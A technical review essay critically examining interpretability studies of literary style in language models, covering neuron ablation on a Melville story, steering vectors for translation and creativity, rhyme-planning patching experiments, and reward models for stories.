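In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar compared Herman Melville's "Bartleby, the Scrivener" with an imitation by GPT-4. Each text had about 14,000 words. Enkhbayar split both into chunks of 512 tokens, ran them through GPT-2 Medium, and averaged each neuron's activity over each chunk. The analysis covered the 32,768 neurons in the last 8 of the model's 24 layers, and measured the difference for neuron $i$ as an effect size,

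$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\text{Melville}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{GPT-4}}}{s_i}$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's average activity on a text and $s_i$ is its standard deviation across chunks. If $d_i$ is 1, the neuron is one standard deviation more active on Melville.

By this test, 27,122 neurons, or 83%, differed significantly between the two texts. Chance alone would produce about 1,600 at the threshold used. This result is nearly the opposite of localisation, since it implies that the texts differ in most of what the late layers represent.

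That isn't surprising, because the texts differ in much more than quality. Melville wrote one and GPT-4 wrote the other more than a century later, and they describe different events. GPT-2 may also have seen Melville's story in training, but it can't have seen the imitation. A neuron that responds to words GPT-4 uses often, or to a law office, would therefore count as discriminative. With only one story on each side, the test also can't show whether any of these neurons would respond to good prose by other writers.

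The paper also contains several inconsistencies. Its abstract gives a maximum effect size of 1.4, but a table lists a neuron with 3.12. In the ablation results, neuron 3395 in layer 18 is the most important of the top ten, yet it is missing from the table's top twenty. The numbers may come from two different runs. The methods section sets a significance threshold of about $10^{-8}$ to allow for the large number of tests, but the count of 27,122 uses 0.05. Far fewer neurons would pass the stricter threshold, because with samples of this size it requires an effect of about 0.67, compared with about 0.22 for the looser one.

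The number of chunks doesn't fit either. A text of 14,000 words has perhaps 18,000 to 20,000 tokens, which would give about 50 chunks with the stated overlap of 128 tokens. Enkhbayar reports 156 for Melville. Starting a new chunk every 128 tokens would give roughly that many, and neighbouring chunks would share three quarters of their text. If so, most of the story appears in four chunks, and the significance test counts the same evidence about four times.

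### Ablating the neurons

Enkhbayar then set some of the most discriminative neurons to zero while GPT-2 wrote 250-token continuations of three openings in the style of the story. A style score combined the proportion of short words, average sentence length and comma density. The score was 0.793 without ablation.

| Neurons ablated | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 in layer 21 | −13.4% |
| 2 in layer 21 | about 0 |
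| 5 in layer 21 | −8.0% |
| 10 in layer 21 | +10.8% |
| 20 in layer 21 | +14.0% |
| 50 in layer 21 | +25.7% |
| Layers 20 and 21 | −11.4% |
| Layers 20 to 22 | −1.8% |
| Layers 19 to 22 | −20.7% |

Enkhbayar emphasises the ablation of 50 neurons, which raised the score to 0.997, and concludes that neurons active on literary text can interfere with writing it. But ablating neurons in several layers at once lowered the score in every case, and some of the smaller ablations in layer 21 raised it while others lowered it. The score depends on three randomly sampled continuations, so much of this variation could be noise. Enkhbayar doesn't report ablating 50 randomly chosen neurons, which would have helped to show whether it was.

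Even a reliable rise in this score would be weak evidence of better writing. The invented sentence "He sat, and he was sad, and it was so, and he sat, and it was so" does well on all three measures, but Melville's famous line "I would prefer not to" is short and has no commas. Damaged models often repeat short phrases, so an ablation could raise the score by making the prose worse. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the score may not capture literary quality and that this could explain the paradox.

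Ablation may also have changed the score partly by interrupting the model's recall of Melville's story. The paper prints a sample in which the unmodified model continues the opening almost in Melville's own words, describing an "interesting and somewhat singular set of men".

The paper's own steering experiments are the best evidence against its interpretation. Enkhbayar took the 20 neurons in each layer with the strongest preference for Melville and multiplied their activity by 2.5. Short words rose from 38% to 46% of the output, sentences grew from 18.4 to 21.8 words, and commas became more frequent, so all three components of the score increased. If the neurons suppressed literary style, amplifying them should have lowered these components.

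The two experiments may have used different neurons. For the ablations, neurons were ranked by the absolute value of their effect size, so some of the 50 could have been more active on GPT-4's text. Removing those might well make the output more like Melville's.

### Why reading and generating can come apart

The general claim, that a neuron active on good prose need not help to produce it, is still correct. GPT-2 has no separate mode for reading. It processes Melville's text and its own output in the same way, and predicts a next token each time. But a neuron's activity is only half of its effect on that prediction. If we ignore later layers and the final rescaling of the vectors, neuron $i$ changes the logit of word $w$ by

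$$\Delta \ell_w = a_i \, (v_i \cdot u_w)$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activity, $v_i$ is the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream, and $u_w$ is the vector the model uses to score $w$. Comparing two texts measures only $a_i$. The second factor can be positive or negative for any given word.

Suppose a neuron becomes active just after a comma and makes another comma less likely. It will be more active on Melville because he uses many commas. If its activity is 2 and each unit of activity changes the comma's logit by −0.3, it lowers that logit by 0.6. Ablating it would then raise the odds of a comma by about 80%. The neuron would therefore appear to favor literary prose when activations are compared, but to work against it when it is ablated.

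Differences in activation are useful for choosing which components to patch, but only an intervention can show what those components do. An experimenter has to test a component's effect on both the model's writing and its judgments of prose quality before claiming that it affects both.

### Two translators of one novel

Translations of the same literary passage can differ in quality while the content stays much the same. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used novels in seven languages, including *Pinocchio* and *Crime and Punishment*. Each paragraph had two published English translations and one by the model under study. For example, the sea in *Pinocchio* "plays funny tricks" in one translator's version and "makes of these jokes" in a small Gemma model's.

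They computed a steering vector from 20 examples by averaging the difference between the model's internal states for one translator's versions and for the machine's. They then added this vector, multiplied by two, to the states while the model translated new paragraphs. A classifier trained on all three versions estimated the probability that the output came from each translator or from the machine. The figure for the translator who was not the target is calculated by subtracting one reported probability from another.

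| Model | Target translator, before and after | Other translator, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.19 |

Nearly all the gain went to the target translator, and in the smallest model the other translator's probability fell by half. Both columns should have risen together if the vector had captured what human translators have in common. A contrast between one person's prose and a machine's seems to capture mainly that person's habits, even when the content is the same. This problem is probably much worse for the neurons found with "Bartleby". Using only passages by Woolf would cause it too, because a component that restores her style could raise the rating of a degraded copy without responding to good writing in general. Using many authors should reduce the problem,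 because their habits differ and would partly cancel out.

Steering barely changed a standard automatic measure of translation quality, moving it by at most 0.02. Scalena and colleagues also tried adjusting sparse features instead of adding one vector. At extreme strengths, the classifier's confidence that a human had written the output approached 100% for some languages, although the text was mostly nonsense. A classifier trained to tell good passages from degraded ones could fail in the same way if used as a readout.

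### Steering towards creativity and strangeness

Differences in content can easily enter the contrast, as they did in an early attempt to find a direction for creativity. In *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024) took 500 creative writing prompts and had GPT-4o write uncreative versions of them. They then subtracted Llama3-8B's average internal state on the uncreative prompts from its average on the originals. In one original prompt, a space tanker crashes and spills its cargo, while in the uncreative version it "delivers its cargo without incident". This pair contrasts an eventful instruction with an uneventful one, and neither is a sample of good or bad prose.

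Adding the direction changed the model's stories. A human annotator and the larger Llama3-70B were about equally good at picking the steered story from a pair, with agreement above 70%, while Llama3-8B was poor at it. But in the printed example, the unsteered model only comments on the prompt and asks the user a question, while the steered one starts telling a story, so an annotator could prefer the steered output without judging its prose. Olson and colleagues also found that the steered stories had internal states closer to the creativity direction, and took this as evidence that the model tracks creativity. This reasoning is nearly circular, because they had just added the direction to those states.

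In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, Vechtomova, French and colleagues designed their pairs much more carefully. They wanted Llama 3.1 8B to write in the style of Andrei Tarkovsky's and David Lynch's films, in which impossible things happen in ordinary settings without explanation. With help from a Claude model, they wrote 60 pairs of passages. One passage in each pair describes a scene in flat prose, and the other describes a similar scene in a strange, literary way. Their lengths match to within 15%. Because both passages come from the same process, neither fame nor machine authorship can explain the difference between them.

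The steering vector at a given layer is the average difference over the $n$ pairs, rescaled to length 1:

$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right), \qquad \hat{u} = \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

where $h(x_i^{+})$ and $h(x_i^{-})$ are the average states over the last 32 tokens of the literary and the flat passage. During generation they added $\alpha\hat{u}$ at layer 13 and let the strength fade to zero over the first 200 tokens. Patching gives a component a state that some real text produced, but $\alpha$ can be as large as the experimenter likes, so steering can push the model into states that no text would produce.

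Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the results on seven scales from 1 to 5. In the training pairs, the literary passages scored 3.4 points higher than the flat ones on strangeness and 2.5 points higher on register, which measures how far the language is from plain prose. Moderate steering raised register from about 1.8 to 3.3, but strangeness stayed between 1.2 and 1.6. Strangeness reached 3.5 only at the highest strength, where coherence fell to about 2.7. The vector therefore mainly changed other qualities, although the two sets of passages differed most in strangeness.

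The prose from moderate steering was also not obviously better. One sample describes a coat that hung "like a ghost of another era", which is close to a cliché, so a judge that overrates ornate prose could easily make a component that raises register look sensitive to quality. During development, Vechtomova and colleagues noticed that their own judge scored ornate prose about as highly as more original prose until they required it to give a reason before each rating.

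To isolate strangeness, they wrote two further sets of 12 pairs in which both passages are literary, with about equal register and imagery, but only one contains an impossible event, such as a reflection that moves by itself. Used alone, the new vector had no visible effect at low strength and produced endless repetition at high strength. Adding it at layer 14 together with the first vector at layer 13 gave strangeness ratings of about 2 to 3.3, and the output was usually more coherent than with the first vector at full strength. One story about a commuter contains the lines "The bus was late. The bus was early. The bus was now."

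Two artists and four computer science students then read 16 stories without knowing how the model had produced each one. Their average strangeness rating was 1.4 for unsteered stories, 2.0 for stories steered with the first vector, and 3.8 for stories steered with both. GPT-4o rescored all the outputs and ranked them much as Claude had. The change in strangeness therefore seems real, though there were only six readers. However, no one assessed whether the stranger stories were better written.

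Which passage in each of these pairs succeeds is a matter of taste, and this affects how to label degraded passages. The successful passage in these pairs contains an impossible event, but in a scrambled image, such as a bowl that wears away rain, the impossibility is the damage. A component that responds only to impossibility would therefore appear to raise quality in one dataset and lower it in the other.

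The method these researchers used to choose a layer would also be useful before patching. They measured whether the difference between the two sides of a pair pointed in the same direction across pairs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the best layer, the average within a set was 0.65 for the first pairs and 0.46 for the pairs matched on register and imagery. Much of the original agreement may therefore have come from register, though the two kinds of pair also differ in other ways. An experimenter could compute the same figure for passages degraded with clichés, scrambled images and broken rhythm. If the differences point in unrelated directions, a single set of quality-sensitive components is less likely to exist. High agreement would be harder to interpret, because shared changes unrelated to quality would also produce it.

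### Sparse features for machine text and storytelling

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To try to separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a model's internal states from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If literary habits have their own features, an experimenter could patch those instead of whole heads or layers.

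Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features of Gemma 2 2B that distinguish human from machine text. Their data included text from many generators and ranged from scientific papers to Reddit posts. They then amplified or weakened each feature while the model wrote, and had GPT-4o describe the change. According to GPT-4o, amplifying one feature led to long-winded introductions, another to repetition, and a third to overconfident claims. Editors also complain about several of these faults.

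But amplifying a feature often has quite a different effect from the one suggested by the texts that activate it. One feature was most active on documents that had lost their mathematical symbols through conversion errors, yet GPT-4o described its effect on writing as more philosophical and metaphorical. Another responded to advice phrased as "you should". GPT-4o called its effect greater formality, but in the researchers' own examples it "turns every response into legal advice". These cases show the gap between reading and generating more clearly than the "Bartleby" experiment does, because each involves a single feature and a visible change in the output. They also suggest reading the outputs before relying on a model's summary of a feature.

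The human and model-written texts also differed in incidental ways. Human texts often had a stray space before a comma, GPT-4o put double line breaks in almost every text, and some older models wrote much shorter texts than the others. Length is a particular risk because Kuznetsov and colleagues added up each feature's activity over all the tokens in a text. They searched for the features most sensitive to length and odd formatting, and only two of these were among the best detectors of any model family. The other detectors therefore probably respond to something more substantial, though it isn't literary quality, since the human texts include restaurant reviews and forum arguments.

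Zierstek and colleagues started from storytelling instead. A language model proposed 1,632 labels for recurring patterns in their book-writing model's output, and they searched 82,944 sparse features for matches. They kept six mechanisms, some of which were groups of related features. For each mechanism, they measured how much the gap between two next-word logits shrank when they ablated it, so no person or model judged the resulting prose.

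| Mechanism, as the researchers named it | Average support, in logits | Tests in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 0.527 | 83% |
| Investigation of a hidden truth | 0.142 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 0.138 | 61% |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | 0.018 | 44% |
| General explanatory paragraph style | 0.016 | 53% |

A support of 0.847 means that the feature multiplies the odds of the expected word over its rival by about 2.3, while a support of 0.016 raises those odds by less than 2%. Averages can hide opposite effects. For example, the feature for secret or uncanny discovery favoured "secret" over "ordinary" by 0.46, but "romance" over "conspiracy" by 0.74.

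The features with large effects concern what happens in a story, which a pair of words like "conflict" and "peace" can measure well. Only the last row describes a writing style, and its effect is close to zero. Either the model has no compact feature for this style, or the choice between two words is too narrow a test of it.

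## Patching the rhyme word in couplets

Experimenters have patched rhyme words using true minimal pairs. Changing the last word of a line from "fright" to "fear" barely changes the line's meaning, but the next line then needs a different rhyme, and experimenters can check for it with a pronouncing dictionary. These experiments show how well patching can trace a literary constraint across a whole line of text, but they don't measure quality, because neither word is better than the other.

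### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it. The researchers found sparse features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The features therefore affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

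The researchers also injected features for chosen words in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that this worked even with a word like "green" that didn't rhyme.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) lists some limits of this evidence. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, and they didn't report how strongly they injected those features. The model and the tool that extracts its features are private, so outsiders can't repeat the whole experiment. Injecting a feature is also closer to steering than to patching.

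### Swapping "fright" for "fear"

*Where's the Plan?* applies activation patching to open models. It uses five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in near-synonyms: fright and fear, grief and pain, doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night. Each prompt also includes the opening words of the second line.

1. The model processes "She felt a sudden sense of fear", a newline, and "and hoped that". The experimenters save the residual stream at one position and one layer.
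2. The model processes the same text with "fright" in place of "fear". At the chosen position and layer, the experimenters overwrite its state with the saved one.
3. The model completes the second line 20 times, and a program counts how many completions rhyme with "fear".
4. The experimenters repeat this at every layer, both at the last word of the first line and at the newline. Over the five pairs, this gives 100 completions for each layer and position.

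One patched completion was "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with a word that wasn't in the prompt. This is noising, as defined earlier, although neither line is a damaged version of the other and the experimenters could have swapped the labels.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word in the early layers changed the rhyme, but this effect mostly disappeared around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. The newline effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of completions used the other rhyme (95% interval: 48 to 78%). The model apparently copies the rhyme from the word to the newline around these layers and reads it from there afterwards. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word changed the rhyme, but patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer.

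The experimenters also patched each position at all layers at once. The table gives the share of completions that took the other rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

To test whether any disturbance would have the same effect, the researchers replaced the last word's state with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Almost no completions used the other rhyme. This control is more convincing for rhyme than it would be for a verdict on quality, because a damaged model is unlikely to produce a rhyme for "fear" by chance.

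Five pairs is a very small sample, and the newline result at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The experimenters calculated their interval by resampling pairs rather than completions, which avoids the mistake of treating 25 scores of five passages as independent. The difference between 63% and nearly zero is too large to come from sampling, but the 63% could be quite different for other words.

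### Decodable and used

Before patching, the experimenters trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the model's state at the newline. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes trained on the next position. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, and in ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The state at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore contains information about the rhyme, yet replacing that state hardly affects what the models write.

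A probe can succeed without finding anything the model uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later tokens, but the task requires no plan. Similarly, the newline might carry the rhyme only because attention heads at that position pick up information from the word just before it.

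Hanna and Ameisen therefore count something as a plan only if it causes the later word and shapes the words that lead up to it. They tested this with prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". In Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" were active before the model had written the article. Ablating such features made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly, so a noun it hadn't yet written was affecting the article.

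A probe that separated original passages from degraded copies would likewise say little about which components affect a rating.

A patch with no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. When the experimenters patch the newline, "fright" is still in the prompt, and the model can take the second line's rhyme directly from that word. Noising one source may then change nothing, as with backup heads. Maar and colleagues found this redundancy in Gemma3 27B, which rhymed poorly when they blocked attention to both the first line's last word and the newline, but still rhymed well when they blocked only one. In Qwen3-32B, blocking the second line's attention to the last word alone would show whether the newline can supply the rhyme on its own.

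Maar and colleagues also steered 23 open models towards a new rhyme by adding the average difference in activations between lines with different rhymes. Steering at the last word worked in all of them, though less well in the models that were weakest at rhyming. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Size alone can't explain this, since Gemma2 9B uses the newline and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B apparently doesn't. If models differ this much in where they represent a rhyme, an experimenter can't assume that quality-sensitive components found in one model will have counterparts in another.

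The newline in these two models seems to carry a sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the line towards "night" and away from "light", or the reverse, they changed the chosen word's frequency by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

### Single heads and groups of heads

Patching single heads would not have revealed the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B. *Where's the Plan?* reports that patching heads one at a time at the newline in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect. The readout may have missed small effects, because a head that raised the share of "fear" rhymes by one percentage point would change only about one completion in 100.

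The experimenters then ranked the heads by how much of their attention from the newline went to the last word. For three heads, the share was at least 95%. Patching these three together still had almost no effect, but patching the top five produced the other rhyme in 46% of completions. That is about three quarters of the 63% from replacing the whole state at the best layer.

A stricter method, path patching, tests one route through the model. The experimenters first replaced only the last word's state with the one for "fear" and saved each head's resulting output at the newline. They then inserted the saved outputs of the five heads into an otherwise untouched run on the "fright" prompt. This made 57% of completions rhyme with "fear", which is 90% of the full effect. Patching random heads, heads that attended to the comma, or MLPs at the newline had no effect. When the experimenters patched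 15 heads, the rate fell to 32%.

The 90% figure is imprecise, since it depends on the same five pairs and its interval extends past 100%. But the difference between the results for three heads and five is a warning for work on prose. An experimenter who tested heads one at a time and found nothing might wrongly conclude that no components respond to quality.

Maar and colleagues patched a later stage of the process in Gemma2 9B, where two heads bring the rhyme from the end of the first line to the words of the second. They started with a line ending in "brick". Without steering, the model preferred to end the next line with "every trick", and with steering towards "rain" it preferred "sun and rain". The readout was the logit of the first word of the steered ending minus that of the unsteered one. It was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. When they removed the steering but gave the two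 heads the outputs they had produced under it, the readout was 4.61, so the recovery score is

$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} \approx 0.89$$

In the other three couplets Maar and colleagues tested, the score ranged from 0.59 to 0.93. Four couplets is again a very small sample, and they chose positions where steering had changed the model's predictions a lot. They also found that the heads carrying the rhyme contributed little when the model answered questions, so these heads don't simply respond to any contrast.

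Finding such a group is much harder without a word to look for. The 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in the large model mentioned earlier can form about 700,000 pairs and 20 trillion groups of five. In the couplets, the experimenters narrowed the search by looking for heads that attended to the rhyme word, but a paragraph with broken rhythm has no single word that the relevant heads should attend to.

### A null result in a small model

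Jacopin ran a similar patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. The poems came in pairs that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set up a different rhyme in each poem. Jacopin copied the state at the newline after that word from one poem into the other, at every layer, and had the model write the fourth line. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without patching. This difference could easily be chance, and the experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

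Gemma 2 2B doesn't rhyme reliably, which limits how large the effect could have been. Without patching, only 357 of the 1,260 lines kept the poem's own rhyme, so a patch that transferred the rhyme perfectly might have redirected only about 350 lines. The 11 lines that were redirected are still only about 3% of that.

Jacopin's controls are more thorough than those in most studies of this kind, and two of them would transfer well to prose. One patches a prompt with its own saved state. As expected, this changed nothing in any of the 42 runs, so saving and restoring states did not itself disturb the model. The other uses a donor poem whose third line ends in a different word with the same rhyme. The number of lines with the poem's own rhyme fell from 136 of 420 to 114, which could be chance. A much larger fall would have suggested that a state from any other poem could disrupt rhyming. The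 equivalent for prose would be a donor passage with different wording but equally good style.

Another control patched a position before the changed word, where the two poems should have identical states. An early version of the code failed this test, which exposed a bug.

The states at the newline differed between the two poems, so identical inputs don't explain why the patch had no effect on rhyme. The patch also changed the text slightly. With it, 33 lines opened with the word that ended the donor's third line, compared with 4 without it. The experiment didn't include a patch at the rhyme word itself, which could have shown that the method can change a rhyme in this model. *Where's the Plan?* suggests that such a patch could work, since patching the last word changed the rhyme in 37% of completions by the even smaller Gemma-3-1B.

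Jacopin doesn't claim to have refuted planning, and small models may still write towards a rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. If the model had chosen the second line's earlier words to fit a rhyme, those words should still make that rhyme more likely. In all 23 models, including those with 1 billion parameters, the replacement had the original rhyme more often than chance. These models could be reading the rhyme from the first line's last word as they write, without storing it at the newline. Hanna and Ameisen are more sceptical about long-range planning, and found that even their larger Qwen3 models seldom planned far ahead in couplets.

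### When the intervention satisfies the readout

Before patching, Jacopin injected features into four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and got a false positive that could easily recur with prose. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting the word "around" at the newline before the last line seemed to change the rhyme. The number of lines with an "around" rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, a statistically significant increase.

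But "around" had become the first word in 703 of the 720 lines, and some lines used it again at the end. One typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected word and still ends with the poem's own rhyme. When Jacopin counted only lines that didn't contain "around" anywhere, the number of matching rhymes fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but the other criteria led to the same conclusion.

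In a prose experiment, a patch might similarly make the model insert one ornate word from the original passage, and a judge might rate the continuation higher for that word alone. The experimenter should therefore also compare ratings after excluding continuations that contain words found only in the original passage.

### What rhyme has that prose lacks

Rhyme is easy to patch because one word can change it, a program can check it, and it falls at a known place. Imagery, cliché and prose rhythm each lack at least one of these properties.

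| Property | Can one word change it? | Can a program check it? | Is its position known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | Yes | Yes, with a pronouncing dictionary | Yes, the end of the line |
| Imagery | Sometimes | No | No |
| Cliché | Sometimes, but often a whole phrase | Partly, with a list of stock phrases | Only within a set phrase |
| Prose rhythm | Rarely | It can count stresses, but not judge them | No |

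Changing one word, "bowl" to "dip", in "Rain had worn the step to a shallow bowl" weakens the image. But the next sentence doesn't have to match that word the way the second line of a couplet has to rhyme with the first, so there's nothing definite to count. Even for rhyme the check is imperfect, because the dictionary doesn't cover every valid rhyme.

Set phrases come closer. An experimenter could patch activations from another phrase into "as smooth as" and measure the logit of "glass". The same method would work for an idiom such as "kick the bucket". This would probably locate components that predict how familiar phrases end, rather than components that respond to whether a phrase is tired.

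Metre in verse is more promising than rhythm in prose because the earlier lines set a pattern that the next one should follow, and a program can check the stresses against it. Prose has no such pattern, and a run of short sentences can be clumsy in one paragraph but right in another. However, changing the metre convincingly usually means changing several words, and the result is spread over a whole line.

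The couplet experiments would come closer to testing quality if the model rated finished couplets as verse, with and without their rhymes. For example, if the first line ends in "fright" and the second is "and hoped that dawn would end the night", replacing "night" with "dark" breaks the rhyme but keeps most of the meaning. The experimenter would still have to separate the effect of the lost rhyme from that of surprisal, because "night" is presumably much easier to predict than "dark" in a rhyming poem.

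## Patching models that judge preference and relevance

A model that evaluates text produces a score or a verdict, so the experimenter doesn't need a rhyme or a next word to stand in for quality. Researchers have patched reward models, search rankers and language models prompted to act as judges. Most of their text pairs contrast better answers with worse ones or correct summaries with faulty ones, and none contrasts good prose with bad.

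### From a passage to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last step. Where a language model computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary, a reward model takes the residual stream at the final token, $h_{\text{final}}$, and computes one number:

$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{final}} + b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on pairs of answers in which people or models preferred one. Training adjusts the model so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

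$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If the rewards differ by 1.5, the model predicts that 82% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. This prediction depends only on the difference, so a reward of 3 can't be interpreted by itself.

The residual stream is a sum, so the reward is also a sum, apart from a final rescaling of the vector. Each attention block or MLP contributes $w$ multiplied by what it added to the stream. Researchers call this calculation attribution. It requires no intervention, but it doesn't show what would happen if a component behaved differently.

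A prompted judge still outputs logits over its vocabulary, so its readout is the logit difference between two verdict words, such as "Yes" and "No", or the expected rating, both described earlier. Computing the logits for the verdict words involves components that a reward model doesn't need.

### Patching two reward models

Mohammed Suhail Nadaf's library *reward-lens* patches reward models using a preferred and a dispreferred answer to the same prompt. It offers denoising, noising and zero ablation. In this library, noising copies the dispreferred answer's states into the run on the preferred answer. The library divides each effect by the original gap in reward, so a noising effect of 1 means the patch removed the whole preference.

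Nadaf tested two models with 8 billion parameters each, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf used about 695 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity.

In the table, "depth" is how far through the layers the gap between the two answers first reached half its final size. The last column for each model gives the rank correlation between the sizes of the attribution effects and the noising effects.

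| Pairs | Skywork: depth | Gap in reward | Correlation | ArmoRM: depth | Gap in reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | −0.45 | 0.73 | 0.08 | −0.28 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | −0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 | +0.08 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | −0.26 | 0.64 | 0.02 | +0.13 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | – | 0.68 | 0.05 | – |

Attribution and patching gave different results about which components matter. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors by attribution in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every model and category tested. But on the Skywork helpfulness pair, patching the late MLPs had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30.3. Nadaf explains this by redundancy, since other paths can compensate for a missing late MLP but not for a damaged early layer.

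That explanation can't be right for the last MLP, because no later component can compensate for it. A more likely cause is that the library copies states position by position and stops when the shorter answer ends. If the preferred answer is longer, its final token keeps its own state. The reward depends on the last MLP only at that token, so patching this MLP would have no effect, however much it contributed.

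The same alignment could explain why the early effects are so large. A change of 30.3 is almost five times the average helpfulness gap, far more than turning one answer into the other should produce. The two answers use different words, so the patched states don't match the words at their positions, as in the broken-rhythm sentence. This mismatch probably disrupts the processing of the whole answer. Length-matched copies of one passage would avoid much of this problem and make the comparison between attribution and patching more informative.

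The patching evidence is also very limited. Each correlation comes from a single pair, compared across 64 attention blocks and MLPs, and all the reported patches use noising. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested both noising and denoising on a model's temporal preferences and found that noising disrupted them more than denoising restored them. A full sweep of one pair took Nadaf about 30 minutes on one A100, so 100 pairs would take about 50 hours.

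The other experiments used attribution or added directions to the internal states. In Skywork, the ten largest contributors were nearly the same for all four categories, with overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00, compared with 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. The preference directions for the four categories were also similar, with cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. On one pair per category, the gap grew similarly through the layers in both models (correlations of 0.81 to 0.85). If Skywork treats prose like these categories, its largest contributors will reflect preference in general.

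Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts, including confidence and hedging, and added them to the models' states. All six raised Skywork's reward, even though confidence and hedging are near opposites. For each direction, the increase per unit was between 2.8 and 3.0 times its cosine similarity with $w$, so the intervention provides little evidence beyond the cosine similarity itself. The effects in ArmoRM were about a hundredth as large. Nadaf also tested for links between kinds of misbehaviour and reported risk scores of 1.00 for Skywork and 0.60 for ArmoRM, but acknowledges that the test had too few examples, with only one to three of each kind.

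### What reward models prefer in stories

Neither of these reward models is a good judge of fiction. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models scored the preferred story highest among four written from the same premise. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Skywork chose correctly 31.0% of the time, ArmoRM 49.7% and GPT-4o 66.3%. After the correction for guessing, Skywork's score is about 8% and ArmoRM's about 33%.

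The writing-quality reward model from Chakrabarty's group, which Sui used to score continuations, scored only 24.0%. This may be an unfair test, because the model was trained on edited paragraphs and tested on whole stories. The labels also come partly from language models. Four of them first ranked the machine-written stories, and people then checked the result or decided the cases where the models disagreed strongly.

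Existing reward models did even worse when a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the rejected ones. If a language model writes the degraded copy of a human passage, a reward model that favours machine prose may score the copy higher than the original, reversing the gap that patching is supposed to restore.

Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward models on about 100,000 pairs, and the better one reached 75.0%. In about 30,000 of those pairs, the rejected story was a human-written story that a model had partly rewritten to damage its style, tone or logic. This resembles the degraded-passage design, but a reward model could learn to recognise the rewriting instead of the damage.

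Reward models may also respond to length. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen3-32B trained for creative writing. One was trained with a reward model that outputs a single number, and the other with a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement. The first version's responses were 45% longer on average and contained about seven times as much text explaining or praising the writing. The training algorithm also differed, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

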